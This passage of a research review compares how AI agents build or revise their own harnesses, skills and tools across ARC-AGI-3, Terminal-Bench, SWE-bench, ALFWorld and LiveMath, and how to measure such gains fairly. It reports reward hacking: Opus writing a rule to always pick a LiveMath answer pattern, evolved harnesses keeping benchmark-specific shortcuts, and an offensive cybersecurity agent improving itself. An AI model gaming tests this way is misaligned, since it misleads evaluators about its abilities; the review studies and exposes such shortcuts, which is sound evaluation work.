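Lehmann and Vahdati caution that several parts of this harness changed together and that nobody has tested whether the lost memory caused the fall. OpenAI's result gives good reason to suspect that it did. In Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna similarly kept cutting the history that its harness retained. In the ARC-AGI-3 build, the instruction to economise probably encouraged the cut. Across the study, 18 of the 27 final versions were cheaper to run than the first, and half of those scored lower. To find out the most a model can do, an evaluator would do better to fix a budget in advance and ask for the highest score within it.

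### Keeping or rejecting a revision

The builders were free to leave a harness unchanged, but none did. Each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. In each case the builder had read the records of particular games and aimed at least some of its edits at problems it found there, and the result passed the basic checks. An inspector who reviewed only the process could not have picked out the 12 builds that ended up worse than they began.

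Lehmann and Vahdati calculated that results would have been better if they had kept, for each build, whichever of the three versions scored highest on the development games. This rule selects the first version in nine builds, the second in six and the third in 12. The average held-out gain rises from 2.80 to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68, and the number of builds that end up worse falls from 12 to five. Choosing by the held-out scores themselves would have yielded 6.13 points, so the rule achieves most of the improvement possible from choosing among these versions. The harnesses it selects cost more to run, at $9.15 a game compared with $7.57 for always using the last version.

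Lehmann and Vahdati thought of the rule after they had seen held-out results for 24 of the builds. On the three later builds, all by GPT-6 Astra, it added only 0.08 points over using the last version. The rule still needs a proper test on new builds. But choosing on development tasks is ordinary good practice, so someone could have thought of the rule without searching the data for it.

Bad judgement only partly explains the builders' lack of caution. They couldn't play full games while coding, so they had to submit each revision before anyone knew its score. They could have declined to change a harness on thin evidence, but they couldn't compare the old version with the new one. An evaluator could easily automate that comparison. Lehmann and Vahdati point to a method called RRSI, which limits the size of edits and accounts for noise and cost before accepting one. Gains have been reported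 with it on held-out tasks over 20 to 40 rounds.

### Against harnesses that people steered

Much better harnesses for these games exist. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 on all 25 public games with the human-steered harness described in *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026). It ran at xhigh effort, the same setting at which the self-built harnesses averaged 39.95 on 20 of those games. Opus 5 has also reportedly scored 100 with two other human-steered harnesses, VISTA and AVO.

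In Tycho, the model playing the game can ask a helper to write a Python program that simulates the game. The program predicts what each action will do, draws the resulting grid and determines whether the level is won or lost. The harness checks these predictions against everything that has happened so far, and the helper can then search the program for a route to the goal. On the last level of one game, GPT-5.6 Sol used this kind of search to finish in 24 actions, compared with a human baseline of 146.

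AI assistants helped develop the harness, but people chose which changes to make and whether to keep them. During development, the models left notes about problems such as blurry images, missing frames between levels and wrong information about resets. Lehmann and colleagues grouped the complaints, checked them against the logs and rejected any change that would give away information about a game. They tested the remaining ideas on the same five development games that the later study used.

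Lehmann and Vahdati advise against treating the 60-point difference as the value of human steering, because much else differed. For example, Tycho's developers used all 25 public games to choose among four ways of using the simulation program. That choice can't explain much of the gap, because all four options, including having no simulation at all, scored between 79 and 88 with the older Claude Opus 4.8, the model the developers used to make the choice. Even with the plainest form of Tycho, the older model apparently scored twice as high as Opus 5 did with its own harnesses.

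With Opus 5, Tycho also cost more, at about $120 and 600 model calls per game, compared with about $11 and 18 calls for the final self-built harnesses for the same model. Spending alone does not explain the difference in scores, though. Retrodict, another human-steered harness, has a reported score of 99.86 with GPT-5.6 Sol at about $26 a game, while two of the harnesses that Sol first built for itself cost more than $31 a game and scored about 44.

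Memory may matter more. Tycho, VISTA and Retrodict all keep the complete record of play available to the model. Sol's own harnesses kept short notes, and Opus relied mainly on code it had written before the game began, which is risky when the rules are unknown.

A builder decides how often to call the model and what to remember, so these differences are partly failures of self-building and not just flaws in the comparison. But the builders were told to economise and had only two revisions. Tycho's developers also knew the benchmark well and built in knowledge of its format, such as the fact that a strip at the edge of the grid may show lives or a timer. A fair test would give people and models the same budget, information and number of attempts, but nobody has run one on these games.

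If Tycho counts as a permitted toolkit, Opus 5's own harnesses left an elicitation gap of at least 60 points on these games, so an evaluator who tested the model only with those harnesses would have badly underestimated what it could do.

### What changes with a stronger model

The final versions of the harnesses GPT-6 Astra built for itself scored between 92.6 and 97.6. One of the first versions had already scored 97.1, and the other two averaged about 76, so revision seems mainly to have brought the weaker harnesses up to the level of the best.

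A simple harness did at least as well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9 with a harness that does little more than preserve the model's reasoning and compress long histories. The table compares this score with the results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Simple harness, reasoning discarded | Simple harness, reasoning kept | Self-built, final version | Tycho |
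|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3 | 38.3 | 28.6 (high), 41.9 (xhigh) | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.8 | 99.9 | 94.4 | – |

The comparison is rough. Sol ran at maximum effort in the simple harnesses and in Tycho. Astra ran at high effort throughout, but its scores in the simple harnesses come from semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones. Even so, building their own harness helped both models about as much as a simple harness with memory turned on would have.

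Tycho shows that far more was possible for Sol. Astra had almost nothing left to gain, so its high scores reveal little about how well it builds a harness. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra scored 96.7 even at the lowest effort setting, as long as the harness preserved its state. When the harness carried forward only the notes Astra chose to write, it scored 54.8 at high effort. A stronger model seems to need a less elaborate harness, but one bad decision about memory can still cut its score nearly in half.

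Self-building may have made Astra cheaper to run. ARC Prize's run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if Astra played each of the 55 semi-private games once. One of the self-built harnesses cost about $12 a game. The harder games probably account for some of the difference, but difficulty seems unlikely to explain all of a nearly 30-fold gap.

Astra also builds tools when nobody has asked for a harness. ARC Prize tested it in PRO-LONG, a human-built harness that lets the model run its own code during a game. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then wrote others for combat, for predicting the patrols' movements, and for comparing its predictions with what had happened. Astra wrote these in-task tools after it had seen the rules at work. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues,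 2026) found a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 when the agent could revise its harness separately for each game.

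## Better tools or just more attempts: comparisons at a fixed budget

A model that revises its harness between attempts also gets more attempts, so any gain could come from either the harness or the extra attempts. Many of the experiments so far compare a toolkit that took hundreds of runs to build with a starting agent that had one run per task. The builder also receives grades and logs that the starting agent does not. To find out whether building tools is a good use of a budget, an experimenter has to give the same budget to an agent that builds nothing and only tries again.

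Suppose one attempt with the original toolkit costs *c*, building a new toolkit costs *C*, and an attempt with the new toolkit costs *c*′. If the new toolkit serves *N* tasks, the same money would have paid for

*k* = (*C*/*N* + *c*′) / *c*

attempts per task with the original toolkit. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, or $44 for each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and one attempt cost about $6. For the same money, the starting agent could have had eight or nine attempts at every task.

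The value of those attempts is hard to guess. The starting agent solved 20% of the tasks on one attempt. Eight attempts would solve 83% of them (1 − 0.8⁸) if it had a 20% chance on every task, but still only 20% if it always solved the same fifth and never the others. Real agents fall somewhere in between, so the baseline has to be measured. Counting a task as solved when any attempt succeeds also assumes that the successful attempt can be identified. An agent that can't check its work has to guess which attempt to submit.

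The best argument for building tools also comes from the formula. *C*/*N* shrinks as the toolkit serves more tasks, while extra attempts use the same amount of the budget on every task. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether the toolkit keeps working on new tasks, because if it does, *C*/*N* eventually falls to almost zero.

### A cybersecurity agent with eight GPU-hours

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with a fixed budget. The attacker had one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and eight hours on an H100 GPU. The model had to improve its own agent without outside knowledge or help from a stronger model, so that any gain would reflect its own ability. The tasks were security puzzles from a contest for high-school students. The answer to each puzzle is a hidden string,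 so the agent knows at once whether it has succeeded. The model could practise on 54 puzzles and was tested on 36 others.

Wei and colleagues tried five ways of improving the agent:

| Method | What it changes | What eight hours buy | Usable with only one chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Nothing | 33 attempts per task | No |
| Longer attempts | The limit on steps per attempt | 5 attempts of 50 steps | Yes |
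| Prompt refinement | The task prompt, after each failure | 15 attempts per task | No |
| Self-training | The model's weights | Training, then up to 3 attempts | Yes |
| Workflow refinement | The harness | About three revisions | Yes |

The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test puzzles on a single attempt of up to 20 steps. The best method, prompt refinement, raised this to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%, for less than $36 of computing time. After each failure, the model read the record of its attempt and wrote itself a short note on what to stop doing and what to try next.

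Much of that rise comes from a change in what counts as success. The 58% is for one attempt, while the later figure is the share of puzzles solved at least once in up to 15 attempts. Repeated sampling is the fairer comparison, and prompt refinement beat that too, even though the budget allowed 33 plain attempts and only 15 refined ones. Using some of the budget to learn from failures therefore worked better than using it all to retry blindly. There were only 36 puzzles, so each one is worth almost three percentage points, and the error bars reflect chance variation in the attempts but not in the choice of puzzles.

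Workflow refinement is closer to self-building than prompt refinement, which produces only notes for one task. In workflow refinement, the model redesigned the steps its agent follows and tested each design on the practice puzzles. It found a design with a better single-attempt score than the original, but the scores of successive designs varied widely. Wei and colleagues blame the feedback, since the model learned only what share of the practice puzzles each design had solved. Their chart shows the score of the best design so far, which tends to rise even when the typical design is no better.

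Testing used nearly all of the budget for workflow refinement. Writing a new design took 0.06 GPU-hours, and testing it on the practice puzzles took 2 GPU-hours. The ARC-AGI-3 study had a similar imbalance between writing harnesses and playing the games.

### When the agent gets only one chance

Repeated sampling and prompt refinement work only on tasks that an attacker can reset. An attacker can restore a puzzle on their own machine after every failure, but a failed attempt on a live system can change the system or alert its defenders. For tasks that can't be reset, Wei and colleagues measure success on a single attempt, so only three of the five methods apply.

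Lengthening attempts beyond about 40 steps didn't help. Self-training, which fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful practice runs, improved its results on the test puzzles. Training for twice as long made its solutions more alike, so it gained less from repeated attempts. The third option, workflow refinement, amounts to building a toolkit on practice tasks and then freezing it.

Tasks like these, where the first failure is final, don't allow the 33 extra attempts that make repeated sampling attractive. An attacker or a deployed agent can still prepare, for example by building a toolkit. Benchmarks almost always reset their tasks, so comparing a toolkit with repeated attempts on a benchmark will understate the toolkit's value on tasks that can't be retried and overstate what an unprepared agent could do on them.

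### Four ways to spend five attempts

Wang and colleagues compared tool-building with retrying on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line jobs. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini each started from a harness with only a command line, and each of four methods had a budget of five attempts per task. The table shows averages across the three models and includes direct sampling, which is a single attempt, for reference. In the last column, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

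| Method | What changes between attempts | No test results, submitted answer | With test results, average attempt | With test results, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | (one attempt only) | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | Nothing | 72.3 | – | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | The agent reads a summary of its last attempt | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | The model rewrites one harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
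| Per-task harness revision | The model rewrites the harness for this task alone | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

In the first set of runs, the agents got no test results. With parallel sampling, the model compared its five answers and submitted the one it rated best. The sequential methods submitted the last answer. Parallel sampling gained four points over a single attempt, and per-task harness revision, which Wang and colleagues call harness scaling, gained about as much. After five rounds, harness evolution scored slightly lower than a single attempt with the starting harness.

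Each average has a standard error of about two points, so harness evolution probably didn't lower scores overall. The small drop in the average comes entirely from GPT-5.4, which fell from 75.3 to 69.7 while the other two models gained slightly. Per-task revision gave Claude Opus 4.6 its best result, 76.0.

In the second set, the agents learned after each attempt whether it had passed the task's tests. Wang and colleagues list 82.0 for parallel sampling as a single-attempt score as well, but it is the share of tasks that at least one of five attempts solved, so the methods should be compared using the last column. Sequential refinement came first there, and harness evolution came last, three points behind plain repetition. That deficit comes from the results with GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, harness evolution beat plain repetition by 89.3 to 87.1, and with Opus it trailed by less than two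 points.

The average-attempt column shows whether the harness itself got better. Harness evolution scored only two points higher there than direct sampling. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent benefit of harness evolution came from having several attempts, which the simpler methods provide more directly.

These comparisons count all the resources used for building against the tasks that guided it, which puts a toolkit meant for reuse at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran harness evolution on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 with both the original and the evolved harness. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. A test this small could have missed a real gain of a few points. In Xu's experiments, a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained about five points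 on held-out tasks from a similar start.

*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) takes the result to mean that optimising a harness is worthwhile only when the search uses far fewer resources than methods that run a whole population of candidates.

An evaluator can also vary the harness between attempts without trying to improve it. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026), the best of five full runs with one simple harness scored 82.49% on average. Spreading the same budget over different harnesses gave 84.54%. Stopping unpromising runs early and giving their share of the budget to better ones did better still in 11 of 12 combinations of model and problem. An evaluator who has several self-built harnesses of similar quality might do better to use them all than to look for the best one.

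### Where revising the harness paid off

Wang and colleagues got very different results with games. They stopped searching for one harness that suits every task and instead compared sequential refinement with revising the harness for each task. On ARC-AGI-3, both methods started from VISTA with its memory updates switched off. VISTA is one of the human-steered harnesses that have reached 100 on the public games. The agent could take up to 2,000 actions in each game, and its best score along the way counted.

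| Model | Fixed harness | Agent revises memory only | Agent revises memory, skills and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

Scores rise by about 80% for both models from the first column to the last. These gains of 34 and 17 points are far larger than the chance variation that Lehmann and Vahdati measured on these games, so they are very unlikely to be luck. The middle column separates the effect of notes from the effect of tools. For Terra, revising memory added about 5 points, and revising skills and tools added another 12. The agents wrote programs that compared successive screens, recorded which states led to which, and marked out routes. In one game, Terra scored 12 with the fixed harness and 100 once it could write such tools.

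The EdgeBench tasks were five long computer games, including ones about exploring a dungeon, running a theme park and managing a transport company. The agents began with Claude Code or Codex and had 12 hours per game. Harness revision raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4, a relative gain of about 11% across the two. With harness revision, Opus did slightly worse in one game and GPT-5.4 in two.

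EdgeBench's budget is stricter than ARC-AGI-3's. ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game, so an agent that revises its harness could use far more computation than its rival and still stay within 2,000 actions. On EdgeBench, time spent on the harness came out of the same 12 hours as playing. That may be one reason the gain there is so much smaller, though the games and the starting harnesses also differ. An evaluator with a budget in tokens or money should expect less than 80%.

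Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast with Terminal-Bench to differences between the tasks. Agents already solve most Terminal-Bench tasks, and the remaining failures may come from the model's reasoning. A command line and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks the model can do, so changing the harness achieves little. The games leave much more room for improvement, have rules the model hasn't met before, and provide detailed feedback throughout. Wang and colleagues also say that developers may have trained current models on tasks like Terminal-Bench, or that the models may not yet be good enough at rewriting a whole harness.

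Results depend on the method as well as the tasks. Per-task revision did well in the games, and on Terminal-Bench it was already close to the best simple method. The search for a single harness that would work on every task was disappointing, but this study did not test it on the games. Lehmann and Vahdati did, and found an adaptation gap: revisions helped far more on the games that guided them than on others. The evidence from games therefore favours in-task tools over frozen toolkits.

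### Splitting a gain into its parts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, start from a finished harness and work out where its gain came from. They compare four scores on the tasks that guided the search. Two are for the original harness *H*₀ and the evolved harness *H*. The third is for the original harness with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses, for instance through repeated attempts or a vote. The fourth is for the evolved harness with its shortcuts disabled. The gain then splits into

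- extra computation: *T* = *S*(*H*₀ with matched computation) − *S*(*H*₀)
- overfitting: *O* = *S*(*H*) − *S*(*H* without shortcuts)
- the remainder: *G* = *S*(*H* without shortcuts) − *S*(*H*₀ with matched computation)

These add up to *S*(*H*) − *S*(*H*₀), the whole gain.

In one case, a small Qwen model solved 13 more of 48 SWE-bench tasks with its evolved harness than with the original. Three of those extra successes disappeared without the harness's warning that a patch was longer than a typical SWE-bench fix. The warning is a shortcut, because a real bug can need a long fix. The evolved harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls, and giving the original harness another attempt recovered another 3 of the 13. The remaining 7 came from changes such as telling the model when an edit had altered nothing.

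An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and sets up the comparisons, and a person reviews both steps. The agent can miss a shortcut, so *O* is a lower bound on overfitting and *G* is an upper bound on general improvement. *T* covers only the computation the finished harness uses, while Wang and colleagues also counted the attempts used to build it. A harness can therefore show a gain in this analysis even if building it was a poor use of the budget.

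Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method. In 21 of them the gain was statistically significant. Averaging their results by benchmark shows how much the sources differ:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
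| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |
| All | 21 | 54% | 14% | 32% |

The 89% overfitting figure thus covers only the six ALFWorld combinations. In all six, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the harness or skill for a much smaller Qwen model, so no model used a harness or skill it had written itself.

A model built its own harness in only three of the 25 combinations, all with Claude Opus 4.8. On LiveMath it gained 48.6 points, which the analysis attributes entirely to overfitting. On CREATE, three quarters of the gain came from extra computation. On SWE-bench there was no gain. Three results are too few to generalize from, but they offer little evidence that the model had found better ways of working.

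The 90% remainder on SWE-bench is less encouraging than it looks. In two of the five combinations, the whole gain counted as remainder, yet the evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks. One likely reason is luck in choosing the highest-scoring version, which the analysis includes in the remainder because it has no separate category for luck.

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VHarness-SRSI*, do separate it, in a study of more than 4,000 candidate harnesses for answering questions about videos. They write a new candidate's measured lead over the current best as

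measured lead = true gain + validation fit − champion inflation + noise.

*Validation fit* is how much better the candidate suits the questions used for selection than new ones. *Champion inflation* is the good luck that the current best candidate had when it won its place, which puts later candidates at a disadvantage. In one run, the score rose by 8.5 points on the selection questions and by 5.0 on new questions. The gap between the two kinds of score averaged 2.0 points when the builder saw only which answers were right and some counts of the agent's activity, and 3.2 points when it could also read the questions and watch the videos.

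### Shortcuts that held-out tasks share

On ALFWorld, scores on held-out tasks mostly didn't show the drop that overfitting should cause. For the smallest model, Opus wrote a 503-line program with a list of likely locations for 47 household objects and a fixed procedure for each kind of chore. The program never called the small model. It solved every task used in the search and 93.3% of the held-out tasks, although Ding and colleagues had kept some kinds of chore and some rooms out of the search. The simulator followed the same rules throughout, and Opus may have known them from training.

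LiveMath has a simpler flaw. In 21 of the 35 questions used in the search, one option was that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved, and this was always the right answer. All three search methods found the pattern, and Opus wrote an instruction to itself to choose that option. The same option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is always right there too. With the harness Opus had written for it, the smallest model got all 53 of those questions right but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall score of 60% on questions it had never seen is therefore weak evidence of its mathematical ability.

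The adaptation gap can't reveal a shortcut that works equally well on development and held-out tasks. Such a shortcut doesn't have to be a deliberate cheat. It can be kept because it scores well, as happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing log markers.

Opinions can differ on what counts as overfitting. In most kitchens, tomatoes tend to be on a countertop or in the fridge, but the analysis treats a list of such facts as overfitting because the list fits one simulator. If the model under test had written the ALFWorld program itself, the score would fairly measure its ability to complete ALFWorld. It would not be evidence about household planning in general, which is usually the reason for running such a benchmark.

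One way to detect shared shortcuts is to change the format of the test but not the tasks. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search for such changes. On 21 held-out tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harness evolved with an earlier method scored 8.57 points higher than the original. When the layout of the issue text and the order of fields in the tools' output were changed, the gain fell to 3.81 points. A harness that had evolved under pressure to withstand such changes kept 10.48 points of its 11.43-point gain. With five runs per task, however, the drop from 8.57 to 3.81 amounts to five runs out of 105.

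Zhu and colleagues also ran a larger test, with 208 invented accounting tasks that contained known shortcuts. Removing the shortcuts cut the earlier method's gain from 11.7 points to 3.0. But the original harness's score also fell, from 82% to 15%, so the version without shortcuts is much harder, and a point gained on one version may not be equivalent to a point gained on the other. Reformatting is still an easy precaution, because an evaluator can rerun the same tasks with the same grader.

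### A rule that accepts no losses

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) reports much better results for self-building. Each of three open-weight models improved its own harness on three benchmarks. The model's failures are grouped by cause, and the model proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. Each edited harness then runs on two sets of tasks. The model is shown the records from the held-in set but never those from the held-out set. An edit is kept only if it raises the score on at least one set and lowers it on neither.

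Scores improved on both sets for all nine combinations of model and benchmark. GLM-5 had both the smallest overall gain, 3.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the largest, 40.6 points on AppWorld, where agents carry out errands across several simulated apps.

The perfect record is less impressive because the acceptance rule uses the held-out scores to decide which edits to keep, which almost by definition rules out a recorded fall on either set. The held-out set works as a second validation set, and the rule selects lucky results on it along with good edits. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the held-out set has only 21 tasks with two attempts each, so MiniMax M2.5's rise from 40.5% to 61.9% is nine more successes in 42 attempts.

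GLM-5's improvement on AppWorld, from 41.1% to 77.8% on 90 held-out tasks, is too large to be luck. But the starting harness was deliberately minimal, and the edits that were kept mostly helped the agent retrieve complete information from the apps and finish tasks in the correct way. These edits seem to fix what METR would call spurious failures. Removing such failures is very useful to an evaluator, but it is weaker evidence that the method can improve a harness that already works. The main comparison also gives the initial and final harnesses the same number of attempts per task, so it doesn't show how well the initial harness would have done if the budget for building had gone to more attempts.

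Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further*, tested the Self-Harness method on tasks that played no part in the search. They began with three working coding harnesses and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both builder and user. The table gives average scores over four benchmarks:

| Starting harness | Before | After Self-Harness | After HarnessLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 41.8 | 40.0 | 47.5 |
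| Codex | 40.9 | 41.4 | 44.1 |
| Pi | 45.5 | 42.0 | 49.7 |

Self-Harness brought no clear gain, although its settings allowed up to 4,800 runs for each harness and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, that would have been enough for about 80 attempts at each of the 59 test tasks. Xu and colleagues tested Self-Harness as a competitor to their own method, HarnessLens, and used better starting harnesses and a different model than the original study did. The result suggests that the original gains depended on a bare starting harness, but it doesn't refute them.

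HarnessLens used at most 200 runs and model sessions in total. It tests each edit on tasks where that edit should matter. It keeps the edit only if the improvement can be traced to it in the records and a second test, mostly on fresh tasks, confirms the improvement. When Xu and colleagues chose edits by score alone, most of the gain on the three benchmarks they checked disappeared. Edits were often rejected on Terminal-Bench, where two of the three harnesses ended with the score they had started with. The same 200 runs and sessions would have been enough for about three more attempts at each test task.

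## When one model builds the toolkit and another uses it

When a model scores badly with tools it wrote itself, either the tools are poor or the model uses good tools badly. Running one model with another's toolkit helps distinguish these cases. It also tests whether another model can build a better toolkit for the model under test.

Zhang and colleagues, who present Self-Harness, argue that good harness design is specific to each model because models fail in different ways. A model that studies its own failures might therefore know best what it needs. But a model that can't do a task may also be unable to see why, and a stronger builder, or one with different blind spots, might write better tools. Most developers of self-improving agents have relied on an outside builder, which Xu notes is usually a strong model working in a fixed harness that people designed.

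### Writing updates and profiting from them

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, treat building and using as separate abilities. Let *S*₀(*u*) be the score of user *u* with the starting harness, and *S*(*b*, *u*) its score when builder *b* updates that harness after reading the records of *u*'s runs. The gain is

Δ(*b*, *u*) = *S*(*b*, *u*) − *S*₀(*u*).

A builder's *harness-updating* ability is the average gain that three users get from what it builds. Those users are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. A user's *harness-benefit* is the largest gain it gets when those same three models are the builders.

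The study paired seven builders with these three users, and six users with the three builders. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, SkillsBench (starting with no skills) and MCP-Atlas, a set of requests that each require several calls to real online tools. The builders could edit skills, and on MCP-Atlas also prompts and memory, but not the tools themselves. The toolkit was a growing library, and each batch of tasks counted towards the score before the builder saw its records.

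The strength of the builder hardly mattered. The best and worst builders were never more than 3.1 points apart on any benchmark, and their order changed from one benchmark to another. Qwen3-235B was the best builder on SWE-bench Verified, with an average gain of 8.2 points, and the worst on MCP-Atlas, with 0.6. On SkillsBench the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, came first with 3.8 points, ahead of Opus with 2.3. That lead is only four tasks out of 258, too small to show which is better, but one would have expected Opus to be far ahead. On one data-processing task, Qwen3.5-9B and Opus wrote skills with the same five steps, and Opus passed with either skill.

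The design probably understates the differences between builders, because every user attempted the first batch before any builder had changed anything, and those tasks count in the average.

Gains differed much more between users:

| User | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on MCP-Atlas | Gain on SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.6 (from 74%) | +3.6 (from 61%) | +5.8 (from 26%) |
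| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.8 (from 73%) | +3.2 (from 54%) | +3.5 (from 24%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.4 (from 66%) | +3.6 (from 42%) | +15.1 (from 6%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +15.8 (from 26%) | +7.0 (from 28%) | +7.0 (from 0%) |
| Qwen3-235B | +19.3 (from 21%) | +4.3 (from 25%) | +1.1 (from 5%) |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.4 (from 4%) | +1.0 (from 4%) | +5.8 (from 0%) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-strength models benefit most. The SWE-bench column fits that well and the MCP-Atlas column fits it loosely, but SkillsBench shows no clear pattern. They suggest that the strongest models gain little because they have little room to improve. That is plausible for a score of 74% on SWE-bench Verified, but not for 26% on SkillsBench. The small gains are also uncertain because each is the best result from three builders. For example, Haiku gained 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified with Sonnet's updates but lost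 a little with those from the other two builders.

The weakest user, Qwen3-32B, often failed to use the skills available to it. On SkillsBench it opened a skill in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. According to a judge model, when it did open a skill, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, while Opus followed them 76% of the time. Qwen3-235B opened skills as often as Opus but followed them in only 35% of those runs.

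A fault in the harness caused some of this poor use. In one run, Qwen3-32B chose the right skill but put the request to open it inside a longer message, and the environment rejected the message as malformed. METR would call that a spurious failure. A few lines of code could have fixed the fault, but the builders weren't allowed to edit that part of the harness.

### Skills written from the user's records

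Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, ran a similar comparison with frozen skills. Each of six user models first attempted half of the tasks in a domain. A builder model read the records of those attempts, noted up to three patterns from each, merged the notes and wrote one skill of at most 3,000 characters. The user model then attempted the other half of the tasks with the skill in its prompt, so it couldn't overlook the skill. Five of the six models also served as builders. The sixth, Qwen3.5-9B, couldn't reliably follow the format for writing skills.

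*Extraction efficacy* is a builder's average gain over all users in a domain, and *target evolvability* is a user's average gain over all builders. In both cases the gain is relative to the user's score without a skill. Averaging the two measures over the five domains (household chores, spreadsheets, software, web search and tool calls) gives:

| Model | As builder (extraction efficacy) | As user (target evolvability) |
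|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.1 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +3.1 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +3.1 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | – | +0.9 |

GPT-5.4 gained the most from using skills, but the skills it wrote were only middling. In both the GPT and Gemini families, the smaller model wrote better skills. Each builder wrote only one skill per user model and domain, so luck could explain some of these differences. In a quarter of the 150 combinations, the skill lowered the user model's score.

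Neither study found that models do better with their own work. In the data from Lin and colleagues, a model did best with its own updates, out of seven builders', in one case out of nine. In the data from Huang, Xu and colleagues, a model did best with its own skill, out of five, in 5 cases out of 25. Both counts are about what chance would produce. The average gains were also similar. In the first study, they were 4.1 points with a model's own updates and 3.7 with other models'. In the second, they were 2.4 points with a model's own skill and 2.6 with other models'.

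This is less surprising given that every builder read the records of the model it was building for, which showed where that model failed. To do better than another builder, the model itself would have needed information about its weaknesses that the records don't contain, and there is no sign that it had any.

A skill can also help a model when it was written from another model's runs. Huang, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write one spreadsheet skill from GPT-5.4's runs, and it improved the scores of all six user models. Qwen3.5-35B gained 9.5 points, compared with 5.5 from a skill the same builder wrote from Qwen3.5-35B's own runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 1.8 points with the skill from GPT-5.4's runs and lost 2.7 with the one from its own. A skill from the runs of Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. Weak models may benefit more from a record of another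 model's successes than from a record of their own mistakes.

No builder is best on average, but the choice of builder can matter a lot in a particular case. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 gained 4.3 points with its own skill, the smallest gain from any of the five skills, and 14.7 with Flash-Lite's. An evaluator who had tried only the self-built skill would have missed ten points of improvement. On tool calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 4.3 points with its own skill and gained 6.0 with Qwen3.5-35B's. These are some of the most extreme pairs, so a repeat would probably find smaller gaps. The harness may matter too. In a smaller test on the spreadsheet tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini in Codex, the average gain from a skill was only 0.4 points.

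Reading the skills is a poor way to choose between them. GPT-5.4 correctly predicted which of two skills would work better 46% of the time, and only 16% of the time when the true difference was at least five points. It seems to have preferred polished general advice to blunt warnings about specific failures. Evaluators should therefore test the skills on development tasks.

### Moving a finished harness to another model

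In both of those studies, the builder worked from records of runs, usually by the model that would use the tools. A harsher test is to take a harness that one model built for itself and run it with another, changing nothing else. Lehmann and Vahdati did this with some of their ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. The table shows average scores for the first versions of those harnesses on the 20 held-out games, with all models at high effort. Dashes mark combinations they didn't run.

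| Builder | Sol plays | Terra plays | Luna plays | Sonnet plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 4.2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | 1.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9 | – | – | 0.1 |

Within a column, the player stays the same and the builder changes. Sol scores 26.2 with its own harnesses and 0.9 with Sonnet's, so Sonnet's harnesses cause the low score.

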